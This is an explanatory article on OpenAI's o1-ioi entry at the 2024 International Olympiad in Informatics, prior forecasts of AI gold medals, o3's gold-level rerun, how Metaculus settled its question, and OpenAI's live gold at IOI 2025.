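# OpenAI's o1-ioi at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics: the result, the forecasts and what followed

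## The contest, and what was expected of AI before September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1-ioi, a language model it had trained further for programming contests, had scored 213 of 600 points at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), just short of a bronze medal. Forecasters cared because the IOI is one of the most prestigious programming contests for school students, and some had been trying since 2022 to predict when an AI would win gold there.

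### How the IOI works

Each country sends up to four students, who compete as individuals under the IOI's *Regulations* (2024). They get three problems and five hours on each of two days. For each problem, they must write a program that gives the right output for any permitted input within set limits on running time and memory. Much of the difficulty is finding a method fast enough for large inputs. Contestants may not bring books or notes, or use the internet.

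When a contestant submits a program, an automatic judge runs it on test cases that the contestant never sees. The IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), which differ from the 2024 rules only in places, allow 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. Contestants see only their points on each part of the problem and, for any part they have not fully solved, a short reason, such as a wrong output or a program that ran too long on one of the tests.

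Those parts, called subtasks, each have their own limits on the input and their own share of the problem's 100 points. A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask, so failing a single test can lose all of the subtask's points. The contestant's score for the problem is the sum of their best scores on each subtask across all submissions.

Suppose a problem is to find the shortest delivery route through a network of towns. A program earns 25 points for solving networks of at most ten towns, 30 for up to 100,000 towns along a single road, and 45 for large networks of any shape. A contestant first submits a program that tries every possible route. It works for ten towns but runs out of time on large networks, so it earns 25 points. The contestant's second program is fast but works only when the towns lie along one road, so it fails on branching networks,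 even small ones, and earns 30 points. The contestant now has 55 points, although neither program alone earns more than 30.

A wrong submission at the IOI uses up one of the 50 allowed but brings no penalty, as it would in many other contests, so extra attempts can raise a score but not lower it. The limit is seldom the main obstacle for a student with five hours and three problems, but it matters a great deal for a machine that can write thousands of programs.

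The 2024 contest took place in Alexandria, Egypt, in the first week of September, with 362 contestants. According to the IOI's official statistics, the minimum score was 359.71 points out of 600 for gold, 289.31 for silver and 216.97 for bronze. Contestants won 34 gold, 62 silver and 93 bronze medals, so just over half of them received one.

This makes an IOI percentile easy to misread. A contestant at the 49th percentile has beaten about half of a field of national team members, and would rank far higher among all students who enter programming contests. But the field includes only school students, with no university champions or professionals, so even a gold medal does not place its winner among the best competitive programmers in the world.

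### What the machines could do

A language model writes text, including program code, one piece at a time, with each piece chosen partly at random, so it will usually write a different program if given the same problem again. Sampling means generating many separate answers to one problem in this way. A selection strategy is a procedure for deciding which of the sampled programs to submit.

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. It suits programming well because a computer can check a program's output by running it on tests. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1, the general model on which the company built o1-ioi, as the first large reasoning model. Test-time compute is the computing a model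 uses while answering rather than during training; it grows with longer reasoning and more samples.

Most results from before 2024 come from Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests with thousands of entrants. A Codeforces rating is a skill score, much like a chess rating, that rises when contestants finish higher than expected from their previous rating. On the scale OpenAI used in 2024, a rating of 1,673 was higher than those of 89 percent of competitors.

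The first system to hold its own there was AlphaCode, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in February 2022. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a language model that they trained first on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems with their solutions. It did no long reasoning. For each new problem it went through four steps:

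1. It sampled an enormous number of programs, up to a million, with random topic labels in the prompt to push the samples towards different methods.
2. It ran them on the few example tests printed in the problem statement and threw out every program that failed.
3. It grouped the remaining programs into clusters according to how they behaved, so that it would not waste submissions on near-copies of one idea.
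4. It submitted at most ten programs, drawn from different clusters.

Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode solved more problems as it drew more samples. They capped submissions at ten partly to stop a system from trying an unreasonable number of programs against the hidden tests. Without such a cap, the score measures whether any of the system's programs is correct, because the judge finds the correct one for it.

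AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3 percent in simulated entries to ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1,238, better than 72 percent of users who had competed in the previous six months. They suspected that AlphaCode ranked lower within contests than among all recent users because strong contestants enter more often, and so make up more of the field in any one contest. Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, said in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that the system had performed "at the level of a promising new competitor". The average entrant in an open online contest is much weaker than the average IOI contestant.

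When Codeforces users looked through its failed attempts at harder problems, they found programs that stored the answers to small cases and did something arbitrary for the rest. This happened because, when none of the sampled programs solved a problem, the only ones that passed the filter in the second step were those that happened to fit the examples.

AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023, using the same general approach with a stronger model. According to TechCrunch's report on Google's technical paper, it solved 43 percent of 77 problems from 12 contests within ten attempts, compared with 25 percent for the original AlphaCode. Google estimated that it would outperform 85 percent of competitors. It still sampled up to a million programs per problem and relied on a hand-designed selection strategy.

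General-purpose chatbots did much worse. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested several models on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, the national competition used to select the US team for the IOI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 8.7 percent on its first try. Shi and colleagues estimated from past contests that human entrants averaged about 36 percent. GPT-4 reached 20.2 percent when it could both look up similar problems with their solutions and revise its program after seeing its results on the sample tests.

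Nearly all of this success came on the easier problems. The olympiad has four divisions, bronze, silver, gold and platinum, which are unrelated to IOI medals. GPT-4's first-try success was close to zero at gold and above, and even with the extra help it could not solve problems at platinum, the level nearest to the IOI. On 36 problems newer than the models' training data, every model scored zero. One possible reason is contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, which would have raised the scores on the older problems. But Shi and colleagues point out that the olympiad gets harder every year and that 36 is a small sample, so the zero scores do not prove contamination.

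One of their experiments looks more hopeful in hindsight. They picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor its predecessor GPT-3.5 had solved by any method, and had people point out errors and give small hints. With this help, GPT-4 solved 13 of them and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4 could evidently do much of the work once someone steered it past its mistakes, and reasoning models later learned through training to do roughly that steering themselves. By October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 69.7 percent on the same benchmark, with the help of retrieved textbook chapters and solved problems.

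The models on sale just before o1 were no closer to IOI standard. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, its main model from May 2024, a Codeforces rating of 808, below 89 percent of competitors and well below AlphaCode. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, later tested GPT-4o on 89 IOI problems from 2010 to 2024. It fully solved 0.45 percent on the first try and one problem when given five tries. The test gave no credit for subtasks, so GPT-4o would have earned some points in a real contest, but nobody extrapolating from these results would have expected a medal that autumn.

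### What forecasters and programmers expected

Few people made forecasts about the IOI itself. The main question was *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (2022) on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from volunteers and combines them. The question opened on 13 September 2022, almost exactly two years before OpenAI's announcement, and allowed dates up to the end of 2079. Only 42 people forecast on it, compared with 281 for a similar Metaculus question on when an open-source AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad.

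The resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, mattered as much as the date. The fullest version is in *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet, mostly with play money, on future events. It was one of a series whose creator tied them to the Metaculus question and its criteria. The AI had to earn the equivalent of a gold medal, which the market put at roughly the top 30 human contestants, but it did not have to enter the contest officially. It would have the same time as a human, with no limit on how much computing it used in that time. The conditions had to be "substantially equivalent" to those for humans, including the rules for judging submissions. The AI could not use the internet, and its training set could not include the problems or any data uploaded after the latest competition. The contest also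 had to be the most recent IOI when the AI achieved the result.

These conditions allow a lot of computing but are strict about nearly everything else. A system may write ten thousand programs in an afternoon, as long as it submits no more than 50 per problem. The last condition rules out a gold-level score on an old set of problems once a newer IOI has taken place. The market's creator at first also required the AI to be published before the contest, but later replaced this requirement with the ban on training data from the contest. Such details mattered when Metaculus settled the question in February 2025.

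There is no good estimate of the probability Metaculus forecasters gave before September 2024. The question's last median date, 28 November 2025, is from its close in February 2025, when forecasters already knew about o1-ioi. Two probabilities are available from Manifold's market on AI winning gold before 2025, both undated. A comment by an automated account running on GPT-4, so no earlier than March 2023, mentions a market probability of about 40 percent. Another user bought at 12 percent, next to a discussion of a prize for mathematics-olympiad AI that was new in late 2023. The market was too thinly traded for the difference to show that forecasters had lost confidence. One trader attributed a "huge spike" in the price to having just discovered the market, and even the companion market on gold before 2026 attracted only 27 traders.

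The traders' arguments are more informative than their prices. One trader took GPT-4's release as a reason to bet on "no", because the model had done no better on Codeforces than GPT-3.5. The same trader argued that AI had passed humans only in closed domains such as board games, where a system can generate unlimited high-quality training data by playing against itself, and that programming was not such a domain. A trader on the other side replied that language models often improve suddenly on a particular task, so a lack of progress from one model to the next was weak evidence about the model after that, especially if somebody trained it specially for contests.

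A much larger group of forecasters considered a harder feat in RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), a Metaculus question in a popular yearly prediction contest. The 489 forecasters put the chance at about 1 percent, and no AI won. The forecast was good, but we can learn little from it about the IOI. To win a Codeforces contest, an AI would have to beat everyone who entered, often including some of the best adult programmers in the world, while about one in eleven IOI contestants took gold in 2024. A forecaster could consistently think a Codeforces win nearly impossible within the year and an IOI gold merely unlikely.

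Competitive programmers were interested in such milestones but mostly avoided predicting dates. Around January 2024, a Codeforces user, silxi, asked others to predict when AI would reach four milestones and to vote on which would be hardest: winning gold at the mathematics olympiad, winning gold at the IOI, winning a large Codeforces contest, or writing a good one. Few people replied, and they argued mainly about whether AI could ever produce new ideas.

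Codeforces users had made bolder forecasts two years earlier, in the discussion under Una_Shem's post about the first AlphaCode. One of the more popular comments doubted that an AI would consistently solve much harder problems "in the next ~20 years at least". Another user gave it about ten years to overtake "tourist", the site's most celebrated contestant, and a third thought this would not happen this century. The strongest warning came from a user who had hoped to become a professional Go player but gave up after the arrival of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This user recalled that before AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, no good player had thought the machine had any chance. AlphaCode already used simple algorithms correctly, and the user saw no strong barrier between those and harder ones.

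Sceptics of the comparison with Go had a point about data. AlphaGo could generate new games by playing against copies of itself, but one commenter knew of no good way to generate large amounts of new training material for programming contests. Another suggested that, with access to the private programs that contest organisers use to generate their tests, one might train a model by something like reinforcement learning. Such a model would need problems and a reliable way to check its own attempts, but not an endless supply of human solutions to copy.

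## How o1-ioi worked and what it scored at IOI 2024

### Training

OpenAI built o1-ioi from o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. o1 could write and run a program while still working on its answer, so it could check whether the program compiled and passed the example tests before submitting it.

From there, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning with a focus on programming. It favoured hard problems, trained the model to write and check C++, the language of the IOI, and guided it towards the contest's submission format. In that format, contestants write functions with fixed names, which the organisers' code calls. A program that doesn't follow the format scores nothing, however good its method. After this training, o1-ioi could write a C++ program, run it and revise it several times within a single answer.

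### Choosing 50 programs out of thousands

OpenAI combined the model with a hand-designed selection strategy. It resembled AlphaCode's, but took advantage of the way the IOI scores each subtask separately.

OpenAI made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, removing everything about the others. In the delivery example above, the model would have received three separate problems. In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Tossaporn Saengja, who won an IOI bronze medal in 2013 and later coached contestants, says this is a common technique among human contestants too.

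The model then wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, according to OpenAI's description of the method, but OpenAI's account of the contest gives 10,000 for each problem. A problem with six subtasks would therefore have had either 60,000 programs or 10,000, and OpenAI has not said which is correct.

The system could submit only 50 programs per problem, so it had to compare candidate programs using its own tests, without the judge's help. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs for each subtask, and others, called validators, to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75 percent of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. OpenAI presumably did not require all the validators to agree because some of these model-written programs would be wrong.

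The system ran the candidate programs on these inputs and clustered those whose outputs matched on every input, much as AlphaCode had done.

Next, the system scored every program using a function that OpenAI had trained to judge the quality of solutions, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it, which made the system more likely to try a different idea after a failure. OpenAI set the size of the penalties by trying random values in simulations of the whole submission process on problems from earlier IOIs.

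During the contest, the system rotated through a problem's subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. Once a subtask had full marks, the system dropped it from the rotation and used the accepted program to check the remaining candidates. For example, if the judge had accepted a program for networks of ten towns, a program meant for networks of every size should give the same answers on those small networks, so the system discarded any that did not.

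A weakness of the strategy was that the system could detect when two programs disagreed on one of the 256 generated inputs, but not which was right. OpenAI describes no way of working out the correct outputs for those inputs. The system had a reliable program only after the judge gave one full marks on an easier subtask, and finding one used up submissions.

### The live entry and its three scores

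The IOI committee allowed OpenAI to enter o1-ioi in the 2024 contest with the same total time and submission limit as the contestants. OpenAI submitted the system's programs through a portal hosted by Wael Ewida, a member of the IOI's technical committee. The problems were new, so the model could not have seen them in training. For these reasons, its 213 points are better evidence of its ability than most benchmark scores of the time.

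o1-ioi competed under the same rules as the human contestants but had more computing power. Even on the lower reading of the sample count, it wrote 60,000 programs in ten hours, or 100 a minute, and generated reasoning before each one.

OpenAI also reported that the system would have scored 156 on average if it had chosen its 50 submissions per problem at random, and 362.14 if it had submitted all 10,000 programs per problem. The actual score was about four points short of bronze, and the score without the submission limit was about 2.4 points above the gold threshold. A typical subtask is worth more than either margin, so chance could have changed either result.

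Within a week of the announcement, yummy, a Codeforces user on OpenAI's reasoning team, published the programs behind the 362.14 points, having checked their scores on an online copy of the contest. There were only ten of them:

| Problem | Points | Programs | How they earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | 1 | Full solution |
| Message | 79.64 | 1 | Full marks on subtask 1, partial credit on subtask 2 |
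| Sphinx | 71.5 | 2 | Full marks on subtasks 1 to 3, half credit on the rest |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 | 2 | Subtasks 1 to 4 |
| Mosaic | 37 | 2 | Subtasks 1 to 5 |
| Tree | 30 | 2 | Subtasks 1, 2 and 4 |

(The appendix of OpenAI's paper gives 42 points for Mosaic, but this counts subtask 1 twice. With 37, the scores add up to the published total.)

The model fully solved only Nile, and more than 70 percent of its points came from partial solutions to the other five problems. The IOI counts the best result on each subtask, so partial solutions to the same problem can be combined. On Sphinx, one program earned half credit on every subtask, for 50 points, and another earned full marks on subtasks worth 43 points and nothing elsewhere. Together they earned 43 points plus half of the remaining 57, or 71.5.

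With so many attempts, a wrong program might have passed the tests by luck. One commenter on yummy's post suspected this of the program for Message. In that problem, a sender must send a message in 31-bit packets while an adversary controls 15 of the 31 positions, and the receiver does not know which. The program first gives each of the 16 safe positions a different four-bit pattern, spread over the first four packets. This uses all 16 possible patterns, and the adversary's 15 positions can copy at most 15 of them, so at least one pattern appears only once, and its position must be safe. The receiver can rely on that position for the instructions it needs to read the rest. After looking again, the commenter agreed that the program was correct.

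### Why the submission limit matters

The rules allowed 300 submissions across six problems, so the system could easily have submitted ten programs if it had been able to find them.

If 10 of the 10,000 programs for a problem are correct, 50 random submissions have about a 5 percent chance of including a correct one, while submitting all 10,000 is certain to succeed. If 1,000 are correct, 50 random submissions almost always include one. The 50-submission limit therefore matters most on problems that the model solves only once in hundreds or thousands of tries.

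Good selection improves the odds by removing wrong programs. If the system could discard nine tenths of the programs without losing any of the 10 correct ones, 50 random picks from the rest would include a correct one about 40 percent of the time. In the contest, o1-ioi's strategy gained 57 points over random submission, a little over a quarter of the 206 points that perfect selection from the same programs would have gained.

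The 362.14 points therefore show that the samples included good programs, but not that the system could recognise them. The score is still evidence of ability, because random typing would not produce a solution to Nile. Saengja thinks the model "knows" a solution, but so deep inside that it takes 10,000 tries to bring it out. This suggested that further training might make good answers more common, which would make the submission limit matter less.

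People did not always distinguish the two results. The abstract of a talk by El-Kishky (2024), *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*, says that "with enough submissions" the model "achieved gold", although no contestant could have used that many. A later paper, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), reports separate scores with and without the 50-submission limit.

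It is also unclear how much the special training and the thousands of samples added to the official score. In *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran more than 40 models on the IOI 2024 problems. It generated 50 programs per subtask and chose among them with a simpler version of OpenAI's strategy. No model earned a medal within the submission limit, but the ordinary o1 came very close to bronze, as o1-ioi had done with at least 10,000 programs per problem. The comparison is imperfect because the version of o1 that Hugging Face tested may have been better than the one OpenAI started from in 2024, but it suggests that most of o1-ioi's 213 points came from the general model.

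### Ratings on Codeforces

OpenAI also measured the contribution of each part on Codeforces problems. It simulated contests from December 2023 and 2024 in Division 1, the division for stronger contestants, and allowed ten submissions per problem. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended.

The ordinary o1 reached a rating of 1,673. With the extra training, o1-ioi reached 1,807, higher than 93 percent of competitors. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2,214, in the 98th percentile.

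Selection added 407 points to the rating, about three times as much as the extra training. On this scale, a contestant rated 400 points higher than another should finish ahead about ten times out of eleven. More than two thirds of the gain from selection came from its simplest part, the public-test filter. Clustering, generated tests and learned scoring together added the other 122 points.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the IOI score because o1-ioi never entered a live Codeforces contest. OpenAI used the model's results on past problems to estimate where it would have finished.

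### How competitive programmers reacted

Many programmers had not expected this so soon. The first person to reply in the main Codeforces discussion, started by sberens, called the result more impressive than they had thought possible "even in the next 4 years". In another popular comment, a user wrote that gold at the IOI, even with unlimited submissions, was far more impressive than a Codeforces rating of 1,800. Others suspected that the model had seen the test problems in training, and said they would believe the ratings when it performed as well in live contests. That objection applied to the simulated Codeforces contests but not to the 213 points the model scored at the IOI.

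Much of the discussion was about cheating. Codeforces contests take place online without supervision, and in one of the most popular comments, a user warned that this might be the end of online competitive programming. On 14 September, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Mike Mirzayanov published *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024). The rule banned entrants in rated contests from giving a problem to an AI system to get code or a description of the solution. They could still use AI to translate problem statements and complete minor pieces of code.

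The Decoder, an AI news site, linked the ban to the release of o1, but mistakenly attributed o1-ioi's rating of 1,807 to o1. The public could not use either model at that point, but could use o1-preview, which OpenAI rated at 1,258, and o1-mini, a smaller model rated at about 1,650.

Dominater069, a Codeforces user and contest problem setter, tested o1-mini with help from two others. They found it very good at standard problems, which mainly require recognising a known technique, and poor at problems that need several original steps. It failed all five recent Division 1 opening problems they tried. Dominater069 estimated its rating at about 1,500 in contests for mid-level entrants and thought this was broadly consistent with OpenAI's figure.

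Commenters in the same discussion argued about the 10,000 submissions. Dominater069 called this "a very weird stat to quote", like pointing out that an average expert will occasionally perform like a grandmaster by chance. A critic replied that the result meant anyone with enough computing power could get top-level problem solving, as long as they could write tests good enough to pick out the right answer. Both had a point, because an occasional success is of little use in a contest with 50 submissions but very useful where answers are easy to check.

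Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much such an answer would cost. One commenter on yummy's post asked how much computing power the entry had used, and another asked how the scores of the 10,000 programs were distributed. Neither got a reply there, and OpenAI's paper, published five months later, did not answer their questions. The paper also omitted how many problems o1-ioi had trained on, how long the model reasoned about each program, and which programs had earned the 213 points. Without the distribution of scores, we cannot tell whether the best programs were one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so we cannot tell how far the model was from gold under the normal rules.

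Predictions about what would come next depended on whether people expected the model itself to improve. Dominater069 doubted that generating huge numbers of programs and picking one would ever work on harder problems, because every extra step makes failure more likely. If a model gets each of five steps right one time in ten, it will need about 100,000 tries to succeed once. This is a strong argument against relying on more samples alone, but if training raises the chance on each step to one in two, the model will need only about 32 tries.

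Other programmers thought the model needed a familiar contest technique. A contestant who is unsure of a fast program can write a slow, simple one that is almost certainly correct, and compare the two on many small random inputs. piaoyun proposed having the model do this so that it could check its programs without submitting them. A commenter in sberens's discussion suggested the same thing, saying that in their experience 1,000 small tests expose more than 95 percent of wrong programs and take about a hundredth of a second. At that speed, a computer could test 60,000 programs in ten minutes, not counting compilation. The commenter did not know how reliably a model could write the slow program, but thought that if it could do so reliably, an AI with IOI gold might be "just around the corner".

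## o3's gold-level score and the settling of the forecast, February 2025

o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, was already doing what those programmers had proposed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (Minaiev, Clavera and colleagues, 2025), the paper that described o1-ioi, also reports that o3 scored 395.64 points on the six problems of IOI 2024 within the limit of 50 submissions per problem, about 36 points above the gold threshold.

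### The rerun of the 2024 problems

OpenAI used a checkpoint of o3, a version saved partway through development. It gave the model each whole problem in a single prompt, whereas o1-ioi had received a separate version for each subtask. It then sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most test-time compute, roughly those it had reasoned about longest. The system did not cluster the programs or adjust its choices in response to the judge's results.

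Programs written for the whole problem can still earn partial credit, because a correct but slow program usually passes the subtasks with small inputs.

With o3, much of the checking moved into the model's own reasoning. When o3 couldn't easily tell whether a program was right, it often wrote a second, slow and simple program and compared their outputs. In the delivery example, the simple program would try every route between eight towns, and if the fast program returned a longer route, it had a bug. When the two disagreed, o3 had good reason to trust the simple one, whereas o1-ioi's selection strategy had no such program to rely on.

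The method can miss errors when the model misreads the problem, because both programs may contain the same mistake. Small inputs also do not show whether the fast program is fast enough. Minaiev and colleagues attribute the habit to reinforcement learning, but they do not report how many of the 395.64 points depended on it.

### A Codeforces rating of 2,724

An earlier checkpoint of o3 reached an estimated Codeforces rating of 2,724, compared with 2,214 for the full o1-ioi system. A contestant rated 510 points higher than another should finish ahead about 19 times out of 20. Minaiev and colleagues estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants in the world, although the very best participants still solved more problems.

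As with o1-ioi, this was a simulation. The researchers used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the checkpoint's training data. They allowed ten submissions per problem and counted it as solved if any passed the full set of tests. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems.

Codeforces also gives more points for faster solutions, which favours a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, the researchers gave o3 the median score of people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. They added up the points, worked out where o3 would have placed in each contest, and calculated the rating that best fitted those places. They said o3's rating would have been higher if they had used its real speed on a very large computing cluster.

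Selection still mattered a great deal. o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them to choose the ten. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have had about a 5 percent chance of including one. The scoring function ranked a correct program first. o3 solved eight problems on which ten random picks would have had at most a 20 percent chance of success. On average, random picks would have solved fewer than one of those eight.

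### Did o3 make hand-built strategies unnecessary?

Minaiev and colleagues concluded that scaling up general-purpose reinforcement learning was a more robust path than techniques designed for one domain. The IOI result supports part of this, since a strong enough model evidently did not need o1-ioi's elaborate strategy to reach gold. o3 scored higher than o1-ioi did even when o1-ioi had no submission limit, and it used about a tenth as many programs or fewer, with a simple rule for selecting among them.

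It is less clear whether the strategy would have helped o3, because the researchers report no test of o3 with o1-ioi's selection method, or of o1-ioi with o3's. They also changed several things at once. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 to the public on 16 April, it said it had increased both training compute and reasoning while answering by an order of magnitude. The checkpoint used for the IOI problems also had newer training data than the one used for Codeforces. Any of these could have contributed to o3's 183-point gain over o1-ioi's official score.

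Submitting the longest-considered programs is also a strategy that people chose, and it does not work for every model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* includes a comparison on the IOI 2025 problems, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers, from the chip company Nvidia, generated 5,000 programs per subtask and chose 50 per problem in several ways:

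| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters ranked by a tournament | 446.75 |

In the tournament, the model repeatedly compared programs from two clusters and picked the better one. This hand-built procedure scored almost 150 points more than random selection, enough for gold, while a rule like o3's did worse than chance. Long reasoning can reflect careful checking or a failure to find a solution. Reasoning length was more useful for choosing between programs that already behaved alike. When the researchers picked each cluster's representative at random instead of by length, the score fell to 406.49. These results come from another model and another year's problems, so they do not show what a tournament would have done for o3. They do show that good selection still greatly improved the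 score of a model that rarely solved the hardest problems.

Saengja, the former IOI medallist, saw o3 as the next step after o1-ioi. In this view, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce solutions that o1-ioi could find only by mass sampling. Under a limit of 50 submissions, a moderate rise in the share of correct programs can replace a clever selection strategy. But Saengja doubted that reinforcement learning was the easiest way to achieve this, and thought that training a model directly on good worked solutions could probably produce the same result with much less effort.

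### Contamination and the limits of a rerun

A model tested on old problems may have seen the answers. To guard against this, Minaiev and colleagues used a checkpoint whose training data ended before IOI 2024, and they searched for the problems to confirm that the model had not seen them. They did not give the cutoff date, so outsiders cannot tell how close it was to the contest.

Running the test after the event created other weaknesses. In September 2024, OpenAI had one attempt, on new problems. For the rerun, it chose the checkpoint, the number of samples and the selection rule when the official tests were already available. A team in that position can try several set-ups and report the best one, perhaps in good faith. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and o3's 36-point margin over the gold threshold is harder to explain by luck than o1-ioi's 2.4-point margin without the submission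 limit. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test in February, because o3 was not yet public.

Models that outsiders could test did far worse. In March 2025, Hugging Face had found no medal-level score among more than 40 models. In June, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* gave these scores on the 2024 problems, for which the bronze threshold was 217:

| Model | Score on IOI 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 138 |
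| o3-mini, high reasoning setting (OpenAI) | 133 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning setting (OpenAI) | 89 |

These figures do not contradict OpenAI's, because the tests were very different. The researchers did not test the full o3. They used the models' default settings and generated only five answers per problem, compared with 1,024 samples and 50 submissions in OpenAI's rerun. They also took the highest score among the five answers, and do not describe adding up subtasks solved by different programs, which is how the IOI scores. On Sphinx, counting only the highest-scoring program would have cut o1-ioi's best result from 71.5 points to 50.

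The researchers chose five answers because of cost and delay, and expected that more answers would raise the scores. They also suspected that the models had trained mostly on problems where a program reads input and prints output, while IOI problems usually require functions that the judge's code calls. o4-mini solved 25 percent of problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest on its first try, but only 6 percent of IOI problems.

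The results reflect what an ordinary user could get from a public model in mid-2025 more than the limit of the technology. Saengja had wondered whether o3-mini on its high setting might reach gold. It did not reach bronze with five tries per problem, which partly answers that question. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had full marks on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *IOI*, for all 18 problems from three years of the contest. They submitted one final program per problem and received no scores while they worked.

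### How Metaculus settled the question

Metaculus resolved its question as 3 February 2025, the date of OpenAI's paper. The forecasters' last median was 28 November 2025, almost ten months later. Even the start of the range shown beside the median was in March 2025.

A trader on Manifold copied out the full criteria, so the decision can be checked. The AI had to score well enough for gold on the most recent IOI, but it did not have to enter officially. o3's score on the 2024 contest counted because that contest remained the most recent until the summer of 2025.

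The AI could submit up to 50 solutions per problem and see limited feedback on each. The 50-submission limit ruled out o1-ioi's score of 362.14 points, which depended on 10,000 submissions per problem. One Manifold trader had asked about that method soon after OpenAI's announcement, and another had pointed to the limit in reply. o3 stayed within the limit and did not need the feedback.

The time limit is harder to check. The criteria allowed five hours for each set of three problems, with as much computing power as the developer wanted, but Minaiev and colleagues do not report how long the rerun took. Five hours was probably enough, since a model can write its samples in parallel. In their discussion of Codeforces, they explain that on a very large cluster the whole process would take only slightly longer than the slowest sample.

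The criteria also banned internet access during the test. OpenAI ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the paper does not specify whether o3 was offline throughout the rerun. Finally, the AI must not have had access to the problems beforehand, and this had to be "reasonably verifiable", for example because its training used no data uploaded after the contest. o3 met this condition if we accept OpenAI's account of its training data, which outsiders could not inspect.

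The decision was reasonable on balance. The paper documents the conditions that had excluded o1-ioi's higher score, and nothing in it suggests that o3 broke the others, though a forecaster who wanted independent proof of every condition could fairly have objected.

The exact date is more doubtful. The question was when an AI achieved the score, and OpenAI must have run the test before it wrote the paper, but it did not publish the test date. On Manifold, the market on gold before 2025 had settled as "no" on 1 January. One commenter there had understood the rules to count the date of the evaluation. Under that reading, "no" would be wrong if OpenAI ran the test in December, although nobody outside the company could have known. But the market was tied to Metaculus's date, so "no" was correct either way.

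### The Manifold markets and a stricter reading

Manifold's traders were slow to notice the paper. On 23 February 2025, nearly three weeks after the paper's date, their market on gold before 2026 stood at 87 percent. On 12 April the companion market on gold before 2027 was still at 86 percent, although Metaculus had published its result by March. Some of the remaining doubt may have been about the rules, but the trader who pointed out the paper blamed inattention, writing that "apparently nobody on manifold noticed until now". The market on gold before 2026 settled as "yes" on 18 April, following Metaculus.

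The traders had been doubtful even after o1-ioi's result. One recalled buying "yes" in the market on gold before 2025 at less than 10 percent in November and early December 2024. This trader then expected o3's release to let outsiders run the test before the deadline, but public access came too late, and the trader sold.

A stricter question might have required a live entry, under contest conditions, on unseen problems. o3's rerun would not have qualified, and the answer would have been August 2025, when OpenAI announced a gold-level score at that year's IOI. That date was still more than three months before the forecasters' median. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students.

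## OpenAI's gold at IOI 2025 and the contests of 2026

OpenAI's entry at IOI 2025 met that stricter standard. The company entered the contest's official online track for AI systems and scored 533.29 of 600 points, 95 above the gold threshold of 438.30. o1-ioi had scored 213 a year earlier.

### The entry and its score

Only five of the 330 human contestants did better than OpenAI's system, which finished ahead of every other AI entrant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. OpenAI said the system, like the students, had no internet access.

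This is stronger evidence than o3's 395.64 points, because it came from a live contest and not from a rerun of old problems.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* gives the score on each problem in a table, which also shows the scores of the human winner, Hengxi Liu, and of GenCluster, the Nvidia system that the paper describes.

| Problem | OpenAI | Hengxi Liu | GenCluster |
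|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 100 | 87.66 |
| World Map | 93 | 100 | 72 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 65 | 91.23 | 22.09 |
| Obstacles | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 | 446.75 |

OpenAI's 2025 system fully solved three problems, which gave it more than half of its points. o1-ioi had fully solved only one, even without the submission limit. Nearly all the points the 2025 system lost were on Triple Peaks and Migrations. Liu, who got full marks on five problems, also lost points on Migrations.

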